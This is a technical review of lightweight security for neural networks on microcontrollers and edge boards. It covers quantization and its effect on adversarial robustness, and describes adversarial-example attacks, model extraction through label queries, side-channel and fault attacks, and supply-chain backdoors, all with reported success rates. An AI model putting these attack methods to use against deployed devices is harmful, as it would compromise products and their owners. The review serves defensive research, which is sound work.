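# Lightweight security for AI on embedded devices: trade-offs between compression, robustness and protection

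## Small devices, compressed models and the attackers they face

Embedded AI means running a trained neural network on a device's own processor instead of sending data to a server. A doorbell camera can detect a person at the door this way, and a speaker can listen for its wake word. This saves bandwidth, keeps recordings in the building and works when the network fails. But anyone who buys, finds or steals the device also gets the model. A cloud company can protect its models with locked buildings and spare computing power. The maker of a battery-powered sensor has neither, and every security control uses memory, time and energy that the model also needs. Lightweight security is the attempt to build controls that fit within those limits. A control's overhead is the latency, memory, energy or chip area it adds compared with the same system unprotected.

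### The devices

A microcontroller is a single-chip computer with kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory. It usually lacks the hardware for virtual memory, which gives each program a private address space. An edge board is a larger embedded device with an application processor, separate memory chips (DRAM) and a full operating system. Examples include phones and single-board computers such as the Raspberry Pi.

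| Device | RAM | Storage | Clock | Power when active | External DRAM | Trusted execution environment | Neural accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain microcontroller | 128 KB to 1 MB | up to 2 MB flash | 64–480 MHz | 1–300 mW | rarely | on some newer cores | no |
| Microcontroller with accelerator | up to a few MB | varies | hundreds of MHz | tens to hundreds of mW | sometimes | optional | 0.1–0.6 TOPS |
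| Single-board computer (Raspberry Pi 5) | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz | 3–8 W; 5–12 W with accelerator | yes | depends on the board | optional add-on, 13 TOPS |
| Phone (Samsung Galaxy S24) | 8 GB | 512 GB | 3.2 GHz | 5–15 W | yes | yes | yes, 40 TOPS and up in the phone class |

TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. Most of the memory and clock figures come from Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TinyML Security*, and from Heydari and Mahmoud (2025), in *Tiny Machine Learning and On-Device Inference*. The power tiers come from a hardware blog, derekmolloy.ie's *From TinyML to Tiny Language Models* (2026). Published power figures for microcontrollers disagree. The blog gives 1–50 mW, Heydari and Mahmoud give 25–300 mW, and Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021), in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, define the field by inference under one milliwatt. Chips vary, as does the share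 of time they spend asleep, so an energy overhead means little unless the board is named.

The location of a device's memory affects its security. A typical microcontroller keeps the model's weights in flash and its working values in SRAM, both on the same chip as the processor. An edge board sends the weights and working values to DRAM over visible wiring, and an attacker with a probe can read that traffic.

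A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor and its memory that the ordinary operating system cannot read or change. Arm's version, TrustZone, is the common one on embedded hardware. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that, unlike Intel's SGX, it does not encrypt the memory it protects, and that the smallest Arm cores, the Cortex-M0 and M0+, lack it. The popular Cortex-M4 also lacks it, but newer microcontroller cores such as the Cortex-M33 and M55 can include a variant called TrustZone-M.

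A neural accelerator is a block of multiply-and-add units with just enough control logic to feed them. Arm's Ethos-U55, which sits beside a microcontroller core, has between 32 and 256 such units and runs only networks already converted to 8-bit integers. Any operation the accelerator does not support runs on the main processor instead, according to derekmolloy.ie. A defence that adds an unusual layer to a network can therefore slow it far more than the layer's operation count suggests.

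### Making a network fit

Networks usually leave training as lists of 32-bit floating-point numbers (float-32). Quantization stores and computes those numbers in fewer bits, most often as 8-bit integers (int8), which run from −128 to 127. The scheme in Google's TensorFlow Lite, the software behind many embedded models, comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. Each array of weights, or of activations (the values that pass between layers), gets two constants, a scale S and a zero point Z. An integer q in that array then stands for the real number

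r = S × (q − Z)

If a layer's activations run from −1.00 to 1.55, dividing that range into 255 steps gives a scale S = 0.01 and a zero point Z = −28. The value 0.374 is stored by dividing it by the scale to get 37.4, rounding to 37 and adding the zero point, which gives q = 9. Converting back gives 0.01 × (9 + 28) = 0.37, an error of 0.004. Within the range, the error never exceeds half a step, or 0.005, but values above 1.55 are all stored as 127. Real zero maps to −28 with no error, a property Jacob and colleagues required because networks pad the borders of images with zeros.

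Weights can be stored in 8 bits, but the running totals computed from them need far more. A layer computes each output by multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products in an accumulator. The product of two int8 values can reach 16,384, so a signed 16-bit accumulator, which holds at most 32,767, can overflow on the second product. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels adds 576 products, which can total about 9.4 million, well within the range of a 32-bit accumulator.

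The layer adds a constant, the bias, to each sum directly in the accumulator, so the bias must use the accumulator's scale, which is the weight scale times the input scale. With scales of 0.005 and 0.01, one step is worth 0.00005, and an 8-bit bias could not exceed 0.0064 in magnitude. Jacob and colleagues give another reason to use 32 bits: the layer adds the same bias to many outputs, so a rounding error in it shifts them all in the same direction instead of averaging out. Biases are a tiny share of a network's parameters, so the extra width adds little to the model's size. Finally, the software rescales the total with an integer multiplication and a bit shift, clips it to 8 bits and passes it on.

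Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts their storage to a quarter, but the gain in speed depends on the chip. *Edge Impulse: An MLOps Platform for Tiny Machine Learning* (*Edge Impulse*, 2022) reports timings for one keyword-spotting network on three boards. Int8 inference ran 8.9 times faster than float-32 on an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, 5.1 times faster on a Raspberry Pi Pico and 2.1 times faster on an ESP-EYE. The ESP-EYE result contradicts the rule, repeated by Huckelberry and colleagues, that full integer quantization makes a model at least three times faster. Converting the sound into features took almost the same time in both formats, and on the ESP-EYE it took nearly as long as running the int8 network.

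A developer can quantize a finished model or simulate the rounding during training, which is called quantization-aware training. Jacob and colleagues found that quantizing a finished model works well enough for large models but significantly reduces the accuracy of small ones. They traced the loss to weight ranges that differ more than a hundredfold between channels sharing one scale, and to single outlying weights that stretch the range and make all the other weights less precise.

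**Pruning** removes weights, channels or whole layers that contribute little to the output. Developers usually alternate between cutting connections and retraining the rest to recover accuracy. Heydari and Mahmoud report reductions of up to 13 times without significant loss. Setting scattered weights to zero makes a file compress better, but the zeros still take up memory unless the software uses a sparse format. Removing an entire channel leaves a smaller ordinary network that runs faster on any device.

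**Distillation** trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's full set of output probabilities, which carry more information than labels alone. For example, they can indicate that a blurred picture is probably a cat, possibly a dog and certainly not a lorry. An attacker who can query a model can distil it without the owner's permission by training a student on its answers.

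**Tensor-train factorisation** replaces a large weight matrix with a chain of small ones. Split the row number i into several digits i₁ … i_d and the column number j likewise; the entry at (i, j) is then a product of small matrices, one for each pair of digits:

W(i, j) = G₁(i₁, j₁) · G₂(i₂, j₂) · … · G_d(i_d, j_d)

The device stores only the G's. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix holds 1,048,576 numbers. If its row and column indices are each written with five base-4 digits and the inner matrices are 8 × 8, the chain holds 3,328 numbers, about 315 times fewer. A low inner size, or rank, saves memory but can represent only matrices with a good deal of repeated structure, so the network generally needs retraining afterwards.

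High reported compression ratios warrant some suspicion. Heydari and Mahmoud cite compression of up to 49 times from combined techniques, but Jacob and colleagues warned in 2017 that older image networks such as AlexNet and VGG contain far more parameters than they need, so shrinking them proves little. A network designed for a microcontroller has fewer unneeded parameters to remove.

### The MLPerf Tiny networks

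Researchers need common test cases to compare controls across chips, and many take them from MLPerf Tiny, the benchmark suite that Banbury and colleagues introduced with more than 50 organisations. Three of its networks appear often in security experiments.

| Network | Task | Input | Parameters | File size | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | Recognise ten spoken words, plus "unknown" and "silence" | 49 × 10 sound features | 38,600 | 52.5 KB | 90% |
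| ResNet-8 | Sort small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) | 32 × 32 pixels | about 78,000 | 96 KB | 85% |
| MobileNetV1 0.25 | Say whether a person is in the picture (Visual Wake Words) | 96 × 96 pixels | about 211,000 | 325 KB | 80% |

Banbury and colleagues give the parameter count for DS-CNN; the other two counts come from adding up the parameters in each layer, with normalisation constants folded into the weights. The files are larger than one byte per parameter because they also hold scales, 32-bit biases and a description of the network. The "0.25" means every layer of MobileNetV1 has a quarter of its usual channels. Accuracy here means clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The thresholds are slightly below the reference models' accuracy. DS-CNN, for example, scored 92.2% before quantization and 91.6% after.

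The suite also has an autoencoder that detects faulty machines by their sound. MLCommons (2025), the consortium that runs the benchmark, added a network for continuous sensor signals in version 1.3.

### What attackers can reach

Attackers differ mostly in how close they can get to the device. Some can only put things in front of the sensor, hoping to make a lock open for the wrong face or a camera miss an intruder. They use adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. As Huckelberry and colleagues recount, Eykholt and colleagues altered road signs so that a network misread them with up to 100% confidence. Such attacks are harder outdoors because distance, viewing angle and background keep changing.

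An attacker with access to the **query interface** can choose inputs and record the model's outputs. The usual aim is model extraction, which means copying a model's weights or behaviour without permission. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the recorded outputs, then uses it as a free substitute for the original or to test adversarial examples. A proof of concept described by Huckelberry and colleagues produced surrogates with 90% and 69% accuracy on two microcontroller-class devices. Querying such a device takes some effort, since the attacker has to insert false data between the sensor and the chip. Other attackers query a model to learn whether a particular person's data was in its training set, or to reconstruct that data.

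**Other software on the device** is mainly a threat to phones, where a model is often stored as a file inside an app. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review, reports that researchers have extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. A tool named DeMistify made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 apps run outside their owners' control. Attackers may also want to change a model's results, for instance by tampering with the code that prepares an image before it reaches the model. Stealing a model also makes it easier to fool. In one experiment from the same review, adversarial attacks succeeded 89% of the time once the attackers had rebuilt the app's model in a form that exposed its internals, compared with 10% without that access. On a microcontroller, the whole system is often a single firmware image with no isolation between its parts,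 so one exploitable bug can expose everything, including the model.

An attacker in the **supply chain** doesn't need physical access to the device. A supplier of training data, a ready-made model or an update can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. Some backdoors stay inactive until the customer quantizes or prunes the model, as nearly every embedded developer does. Sabotage can also drain the battery. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that raised energy use on phone chips by 14–21% while accuracy held steady. Attackers can also exploit the update system itself. Huckelberry and colleagues examined Minerva, an update system for small devices that checked files for transmission errors but didn't verify who had sent them.

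An attacker with physical access to the board has the widest choice of attacks. If a debug port has been left open, the attacker may be able to read the entire memory. Vasile and colleagues extracted firmware this way from products by Amazon, Google and Samsung, among others. If the port is closed, the attacker can use side channels, which leak information through power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Batina and colleagues recovered a network's layers and weights from the electromagnetic emissions of a Cortex-M3 microcontroller. An attacker can also disturb the supply voltage or clock to make the chip skip an instruction or flip a stored bit. These attacks may reveal the weights or a cryptographic key, or make the model fail without anyone noticing.

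Huckelberry and colleagues scored these attacks on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale from 0 to 10. A forged model update scored 7.5, reading out the memory scored 4.6, and side-channel theft, adversarial examples, extraction and backdoors each scored 4.2. The scale gives a lower score to attacks that require physical access, which is sensible for a server in a locked room. The lower score is doubtful for a product sold in shops, because an attacker can buy one unit and obtain the model that every other unit runs.

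### How research covers these attacks

Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on small-device machine learning between 2015 and 2023, of which 9 dealt with security. The wider literature, which includes work on phones, is larger but weighted towards defence. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, whose review appeared in May 2026, report covering 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. Their selection tables list 61, with 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. The ten earlier surveys they discuss would account for the rest.

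Four of the 17 attack papers, about a quarter, concern model theft. Among defence papers, the share is half according to the abstract, but 27 of 44, closer to two thirds, according to the body of the paper. Six attack papers, about a third, cover adversarial attacks, but no defence papers do. Attacks on availability, such as draining a battery, also have no matching defence.

The imbalance is probably real, but the count of zero reflects the sample more than the field. The sample came from a single database, and the search query for defences named trusted execution, obfuscation, model protection and differential privacy, which all serve secrecy. It did not include robustness or adversarial training. Costa and Pinto, for example, whom Huckelberry and colleagues cite at length, tested six defences against adversarial examples on quantized networks meant for microcontrollers. The sample also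 includes only two defence papers on microcontroller-class models.

For microcontrollers in particular, Huckelberry and colleagues went through the known controls one at a time and judged which would fit.

| Control | Their judgement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot (the chip checks a signature before running firmware) | Feasible | Available on ordinary chips, little overhead |
| Readout and write protection for memory | Feasible, with gaps | On some Cortex-M0+ chips, write protection covers only 4 KB of flash |
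| AES encryption | Feasible | Under 1 KB of code, microseconds per operation |
| Elliptic-curve key exchange | Feasible | Just over 1 KB of code, milliseconds |
| Signed model updates | Feasible | About 55 KB of storage, network software included |
| Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) | Feasible | No added work on the device |
| Masking (mixing random values into a computation to hide its power trace) | Probably infeasible | Up to 7 times the cycles and 11 times the RAM |
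| Continuous memory encryption | Probably infeasible | Computation, chip area and power |
| Repeating computations to catch faults | Probably infeasible | Latency and power |
| TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections | Doubtful | 45–300 KB of code, a 16 KB buffer and a network stack |
| Monitoring queries for signs of extraction | Doubtful | Statistical analysis on the device |
| Pixel Defend (cleaning each input before classification) | Infeasible | Needs a second neural network |

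These are estimates. Those for the networking controls are openly speculative, based on the size of code libraries, and the paper repeatedly calls for measurements of a control and a model running side by side. Some of its conclusions look too pessimistic given its own numbers. In its example, a keyword-spotting network on a chip with 320 KB of SRAM and 1 MB of flash leaves about 100 KB of SRAM and 312 KB of flash free. The smallest TLS build and its network stack would need around 85 KB of that flash, plus the 16 KB buffer and some tens of kilobytes of SRAM, which is tight but seems to fit. The example network is also large, taking 687 KB of flash, while the MLPerf Tiny model for the same task is a 52.5 KB file. The case against masking relies on figures for encryption algorithms, some from a 2000 thesis, but the arithmetic in a neural network is mostly quite different.

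## How quantization changes resistance to adversarial inputs

Nearly every embedded developer quantizes the model anyway, so any protection this gave against adversarial examples would take no extra work. In several experiments, int8 networks keep most of their accuracy under attacks that ruin the float-32 originals. In most of these cases, rounding has only stopped the attacker's search from working, and the network is still easy to fool with adversarial examples found another way.

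### How a gradient attack works

Training software computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the network's error, or loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker who has the weights can leave them alone and compute the gradient for the input instead, which gives the direction of change that makes the loss grow for every pixel. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, moves every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction:

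x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common limit is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. A 32 × 32 colour photograph holds 3,072 values. If the loss has an average slope of 0.1 for each value, changing one by ε adds only about 0.003 to the loss, but changing all 3,072 in the directions that increase the loss adds about 9.6. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically move the loss by about 0.17.

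This sum assumes that the slopes stay constant over the whole step. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) depends less on that assumption, because it takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

If a value differs from the original by more than ε, Clip moves it back to the limit. Attackers usually try several random starting points within the limit. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) reports that 20 attack steps reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a float-32 image network, ResNet-18, from 94.5% to zero.

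FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which need the model's weights. An attacker who can only query the model may see its scores, meaning the probability it gives each class, or just the winning label. With scores, an attack called Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) estimates the slope by raising and lowering one input value by a tiny amount h:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

The Square Attack does without slopes. It adds random squares of noise to the image and keeps the ones that increase the error.

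### What rounding does to the gradient

Quantization turns a network's smooth response into a staircase. With a scale of 0.01, the activations 0.366 and 0.374 both round to 37 steps, so moving between them changes nothing in later layers. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the earlier *TinyML Security*, explains that the slope is zero on a flat stair, which gives the attacker no direction, and undefined at the edge between two stairs.

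Quantization also disrupts attacks such as ZOO that estimate the slope from queries, because the network's output changes in steps. If ZOO's two test points fall on the same step, the outputs are equal and the estimate is zero. If they fall on different steps, dividing by the small distance between them, 2h, inflates the difference. For example, a jump of 0.01 in the output with h = 0.0001 gives a slope of 50. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the rounding of activations. ZOO cut accuracy to 0% on both their float-32 CIFAR-10 network and the networks with only the weights quantized, even at one bit. When they quantized the activations as well, accuracy under ZOO was between 56% and 83%.

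This effect is called gradient masking. The attack fails because the gradient is hard to compute, but the model is still easy to fool by other means. Gradient masking has misled defenders before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that seven defences from a single year of the ICLR machine learning conference depended on it. An attacker who has the weights can use a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding step when computing the gradient. The attacker can also convert the int8 weights back to floating point, attack that smooth copy of the model and use the resulting images on the device.

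### Direct attacks and borrowed examples

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) ran ten attacks on three image models sized for microcontrollers: ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, a DS-CNN for the person-detection task Visual Wake Words, and another DS-CNN that sorts photographs of coffee plants into four disease classes. They quantized each model after training, to both int16 and int8. Quantization hardly changed clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was 88.3% in float-32, 88.2% in int16 and 87.5% in int8.

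They chose attack settings meant to reduce the float-32 model's accuracy to chance level, then reused them on the quantized versions. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a low figure means a successful attack. L∞ attacks limit the largest change to any one pixel value, while L2 attacks limit the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

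| Attack | Needs | Float-32, attacked directly | Int16, attacked directly | Int8, attacked directly | Int8, using examples made on float-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | scores | 24.7% | 72.0% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square-L2 | scores | 47.3% | 46.6% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square-L∞ | scores | 6.1% | 16.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | label | 7.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | label | 11.0% | 22.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

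A direct Square-L∞ attack reduced the int8 model's accuracy by about five points, to 82.3%. Examples that the same attack had found on the float-32 model reduced the int8 model's accuracy to 29.9%. The int8 model was therefore still vulnerable, but the attack couldn't find the weakness from that model's outputs. ZOO and both Square attacks showed this pattern on all three datasets. Transferred examples that are more effective than a direct attack are a standard sign of gradient masking.

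To check the explanation, Costa and Pinto estimated gradients for the CIFAR-10 models and counted the zeros. Zeros made up 70.2% of the gradients in float-32, 72.7% in int16 and 88.2% in int8. A float-32 network has no comparable staircase, so something other than quantization must account for the baseline of about 70%, but the 18-point rise from float-32 to int8 fits the explanation.

Reusing the float-32 attack settings also biases the comparison in favour of the quantized models. ZOO did not change a single pixel of the int8 model's CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that the two points it compares to estimate a gradient nearly always gave the same quantized output. An attacker with access to an int8 device would notice this and increase the step size h.

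The two label-only attacks do not use such slopes. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves it towards the original along the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. GeoDA approximates the nearby boundary as a flat plane and moves the image straight across it. Both attacks were about as effective against the int8 model as against the float-32 model, although they made larger changes to the images.

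### Why some examples survive the move to int8

An attacker who has the float-32 original can also make white-box examples on it and try them on the device. The results varied widely by attack. On CIFAR-10, the int8 model kept 78.4% accuracy against examples from DeepFool and 75.7% against the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. It kept 5.6% against the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner and 9.8% against AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks. Costa and Pinto attribute the failed attacks to quantization shift and gradient misalignment, which Bernhard and colleagues had described earlier.

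Quantization shift is the change that rounding makes to the size of a perturbation. With a scale of 0.01, noise that moves an activation from 0.371 to 0.374 disappears, because both values round to 0.37. Noise that moves it from 0.374 to 0.376 grows from 0.002 to 0.01, because the second value rounds to 0.38. When Costa and Pinto increased the strength of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 models, the accuracy of the float-32 and int16 models declined smoothly together, while the int8 model's accuracy held steady and then dropped at certain thresholds.

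Shift probably explains much of DeepFool's failure. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary, and the published distortion figures imply an average change of 0.001 per pixel value. One level of an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so most of these changes would vanish once the image was converted to integers. A float-32 model behind an ordinary 8-bit camera would get the same benefit. DeepFool's examples also stop just past the float-32 boundary, so they fail if the boundary moves slightly. That is probably why the int16 model, with much finer steps, still kept 46.1%. AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner-L∞ made changes three to four times larger on average, and their examples survived.

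Gradient misalignment means that the gradients of the two versions point in different directions, so a step that raises the loss in one may do nothing in the other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients a and b that point the same way and 0 for gradients at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Costa and Pinto report a gradient similarity of 0.99 between float-32 and both quantized versions on the coffee data, but 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words. The zeros are hard to believe because an int16 model computes almost the same function as its float-32 original. On CIFAR-10, the same PGD examples also fooled both models equally often, which would be very unlikely if their gradients were unrelated. The researchers converted the quantized models back to float-32 before measuring similarity, and that conversion may have caused the problem.

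Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, got nearly the opposite result with two small networks that classify imagined movements from brain-wave (EEG) recordings. The cosine similarity between float-32 and int8 was 0.998 for one network, EEGNet, and 0.996 for the other. They simulated the rounding in a way that still gives PGD a usable gradient. Under direct attack, EEGNet's accuracy fell from about 57% to 22.8% in float-32 and 22.6% in int8. Adversarial examples made on either version reduced the other's accuracy by at least 97.9% as much as a direct attack did. On a Jetson Orin Nano edge board, the int8 models' predictions matched the simulation 95–98% of the time, though the board ran some operations in float-32. EEG classifiers differ greatly from camera models, and EEGNet is weak even without an attack, but this is the cleaner test of int8 rounding alone, and it showed almost no change.

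Pruning had slightly different effects in the same experiments. Removing half of EEGNet's weights left direct attacks as effective as before, but adversarial examples made on either the original or the pruned model were 4–7% less effective on the other. Removing 70% raised adversarial accuracy slightly, to 24.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four classes.

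### Distance to the decision boundary

Costa and Pinto also found that attackers had to alter images more to fool int8 models. The Boundary Attack needed an average L2 distortion of 0.19 on the float-32 CIFAR-10 model and 1.38 on the int8 version. On the coffee data, the figure rose from 7.15 to 25.56. They conclude that lower precision moves the decision boundary further from the typical image.

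Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, offer a geometric reason. Their model divides the input space into regions, one side of each boundary belonging to one class, and lets the regions shrink as the weights gain precision. For q-bit weights and n inputs, the average distance to the nearest boundary comes out as

d ≈ 1 / (2^(q + 1/2) · n^(3/2))

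Each bit removed therefore doubles the distance. The formula assumes that training divides the space as finely as the precision allows. Training does not seem to do this in real networks, since accuracy under attack on the MNIST set of handwritten digits was well above the model's lower bound. There is little reason to expect a network trained in float-32 and then rounded to int8 to follow the formula.

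Quantizing to int8 probably improves robustness, but by much less than the Boundary Attack suggests. AutoAttack examples from the same study, with an average L2 distortion of only 0.17, fooled the int8 CIFAR-10 model on roughly nine in ten of the images it normally got right. The decision boundary must therefore lie within about that distance for most images, and the Boundary Attack's figure of 1.38 mainly reflects a poor search. DeepFool put the average distance for the float-32 model at 0.08, so the gain on this model is at most about twofold. Even a twofold gain helps if the attacker has to hide the noise from a human observer.

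### Copying the model through its labels

Manufacturers rarely ship the original float-32 model, so an attacker may have no model on which to craft adversarial examples. Huckelberry and colleagues solved this by training a surrogate model on the device's outputs. They assume the attacker has the device for a few hours and can feed images in through the camera sensor's wiring. The attacker sees no scores, only the device's decision, such as an output pin signalling that it has detected a person.

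The extraction method, Copycat CNN, requires unlabelled images similar to those the model was trained on. The researchers used 50,000 images from the training set, which favours the attacker. They recorded the device's label for each image and used these labels to fine-tune a much larger network pretrained on general photographs. The resulting surrogates agreed with the int8 CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of images. The researchers then ran FGSM and PGD on a surrogate with ε = 8/255 and tested the resulting examples on the int8 model. PGD examples cut its accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM examples to 50.0%.

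They also worked out how long the queries would take on three commercial microcontroller boards, by timing 1,000 queries on each and multiplying.

| Board | 50,000 queries, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 queries, Visual Wake Words | Square-L∞ attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 2.2 hours | 67.8 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours | 35.3 hours |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 9.3 hours |

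The camera interface limits the fastest board to 30 images a second. The comparison with the Square Attack holds for an attacker who wants to alter many images. Extraction is needed only once, while the Square Attack takes more time with every image, so the Square Attack could be quicker for a handful of images.

The effect on Visual Wake Words was much smaller. FGSM examples lowered the int8 model's accuracy by 12.7 points, from 86.1% to 73.4%, and PGD examples lowered it by 10.4 points. Poor surrogates probably explain this better than Huckelberry and colleagues' suggestion that a two-class model has a simpler boundary that is harder to cross. The boundary can't be the main reason, because AutoAttack examples made on the float-32 original lowered the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's int8 model for the same task to 2.2%. The Visual Wake Words surrogates reached only 70–72% accuracy, compared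 with the target's 86%. Each answer from a two-class model carries at most one bit of information, and 50,000 queries covered only half as many images as the original training set. An attacker who spent a few more hours would probably do better.

### Is the weakness specific to quantized hardware?

Huckelberry and colleagues claim that their attack exploits weaknesses unique to quantized models on small hardware. Their own control experiment, which used the same method on float-32 models, doesn't support this.

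| Task and attack | Accuracy lost, int8 | Accuracy lost, float-32 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 47.3 points | 44.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 35.3 points | 33.7 points |
| Visual Wake Words, PGD | 10.4 points | 12.1 points |
| Visual Wake Words, FGSM | 12.7 points | 11.0 points |

With 1,000 test images, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so these gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. The paper also reports elsewhere that its CIFAR-10 adversarial examples transfer equally well to both formats.

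The argument for specificity relies on a comparison with other attacks. The surrogate method beats ZOO and the Square Attack on the int8 CIFAR-10 model but loses to most of them on the float-32 model. This shows that score-based attacks get worse on int8 models, which Costa and Pinto had already found. The comparison is also uneven, because Huckelberry and colleagues took the rival figures from the earlier paper, where Square-L∞ could change a pixel value by about 0.01, while their own attack could change it by 0.03. Even with the smaller limit, Square-L∞ examples generated on the float-32 original reduced the earlier int8 model's accuracy to 29.9%, whereas the surrogate reduced accuracy only to 38.0%.

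The int8 measurements don't support the claim in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models on edge devices, that transferred attacks often succeed more against quantized models than against full-precision ones. In the EEG experiments, transfer was about equal, and every example set that Costa and Pinto moved from float-32 to int8 on CIFAR-10 became less effective.

In *Breaking TinyML*, a few hours of access to a device that outputs only labels was enough to cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by more than half, and storing the model in int8 made no noticeable difference. This practical finding doesn't depend on the claim about hardware.

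### Four bits and below

Quantization appears to give much more protection in binary networks, where each weight is either −1 or +1. Bernhard and colleagues trained a fully binary CIFAR-10 network that kept 66% accuracy under iterated FGSM, compared with 7% for its float-32 counterpart. But its accuracy fell to 11% under a Carlini–Wagner attack using the straight-through estimator, and to 16% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack built for noisy functions. Its accuracy on clean inputs was also ten percentage points lower than the float-32 network's. Most of the protection was gone at two bits, where accuracy was 6% under iterated FGSM and 0% under SPSA.

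The same study reported near-zero cosine similarity between gradients at different bit widths, and adversarial inputs transferred poorly between them. However, the study trained a separate network for each bit width, and separately trained networks generally have different gradients even at the same precision. The results therefore provide little evidence about an int8 file converted from a float-32 model.

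Gupta and Ajanthan found another cause of masking in binary networks. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

∇ₓ L = (p − y) · J

where p holds the predicted probabilities, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J describes how the raw class scores respond to the input. Suppose a network gives the correct class a raw score of 30 and the only other class 0. The first probability is then so close to 1 that float-32 arithmetic stores it as exactly 1. The difference p − y becomes zero, and so does the gradient. Dividing both scores by ten leaves the same class in front but lowers its probability to 0.95, so the gradient returns. Before this fix, a fully binary version of the image network VGG-16 kept 78% accuracy under PGD. With a scaling factor chosen for each network, attacks on binary networks succeeded almost every time.

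Results between these extremes conflict. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks withstand weak perturbations better than float-32 networks but lose accuracy faster as the perturbations grow. Gorsline and colleagues found the reverse on MNIST, where extra bits helped under very weak FGSM attacks and hurt once ε passed 0.01. The results may differ because Gorsline and colleagues rounded only the weights, so most of their networks had no step that could erase small perturbations.

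In another test by Guesmi and colleagues, quantizing a finished model raised its accuracy under PGD from 8.0% to 15.5% at ε = 0.015, and from 3.2% to 8.3% at ε = 0.03. A network trained with simulated quantization reached 58.6% at ε = 0.015, but this gain may not reflect real robustness, because quantization disrupts some attacks, including PGD. Rehman and Shafique found no gain from quantization-aware training on EEGNet at int8, where accuracy under attack was 22.5%.

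Rounding offers even less protection against an adversarial patch, a small high-contrast square that an attacker can print and stick on an object. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on float-32 CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on quantized networks of a different design. At two bits the patches still succeeded 70–76% of the time, compared with 77–85% in float-32. On the larger ImageNet photographs, success fell more sharply, from at least 96% to 50–66%. Patches are the more realistic attack on a camera, since someone standing in front of the lens can't set individual pixel values.

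### Returning only a label

Hiding the scores takes no extra memory or time, and many small devices already do it because the product only uses the decision. This stops ZOO and the Square Attack, which are already weak when run directly against int8 models. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only labels, and they reduced the int8 CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 6.5% and 13.0% respectively. However, they need thousands of queries per image, and neither produced a working adversarial example on Visual Wake Words, even against the float-32 model. Model extraction also works with only labels, and an attacker who reads the weights from memory needs no queries.

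A device can't hide its label for long either, because anyone watching a lock open or a camera send an alert knows the decision. Huckelberry and colleagues mention power use and Wi-Fi packet timing as other ways to read it. Limiting the query rate would slow an attacker more than hiding the scores. At 30 images a second, 50,000 queries take 28 minutes, but at one a second they take 14 hours, and at one every ten seconds nearly six days. A parking sensor could probably still work under such a limit, though an attacker who buys ten sensors can divide the queries among them.

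## Training a small model to resist adversarial inputs

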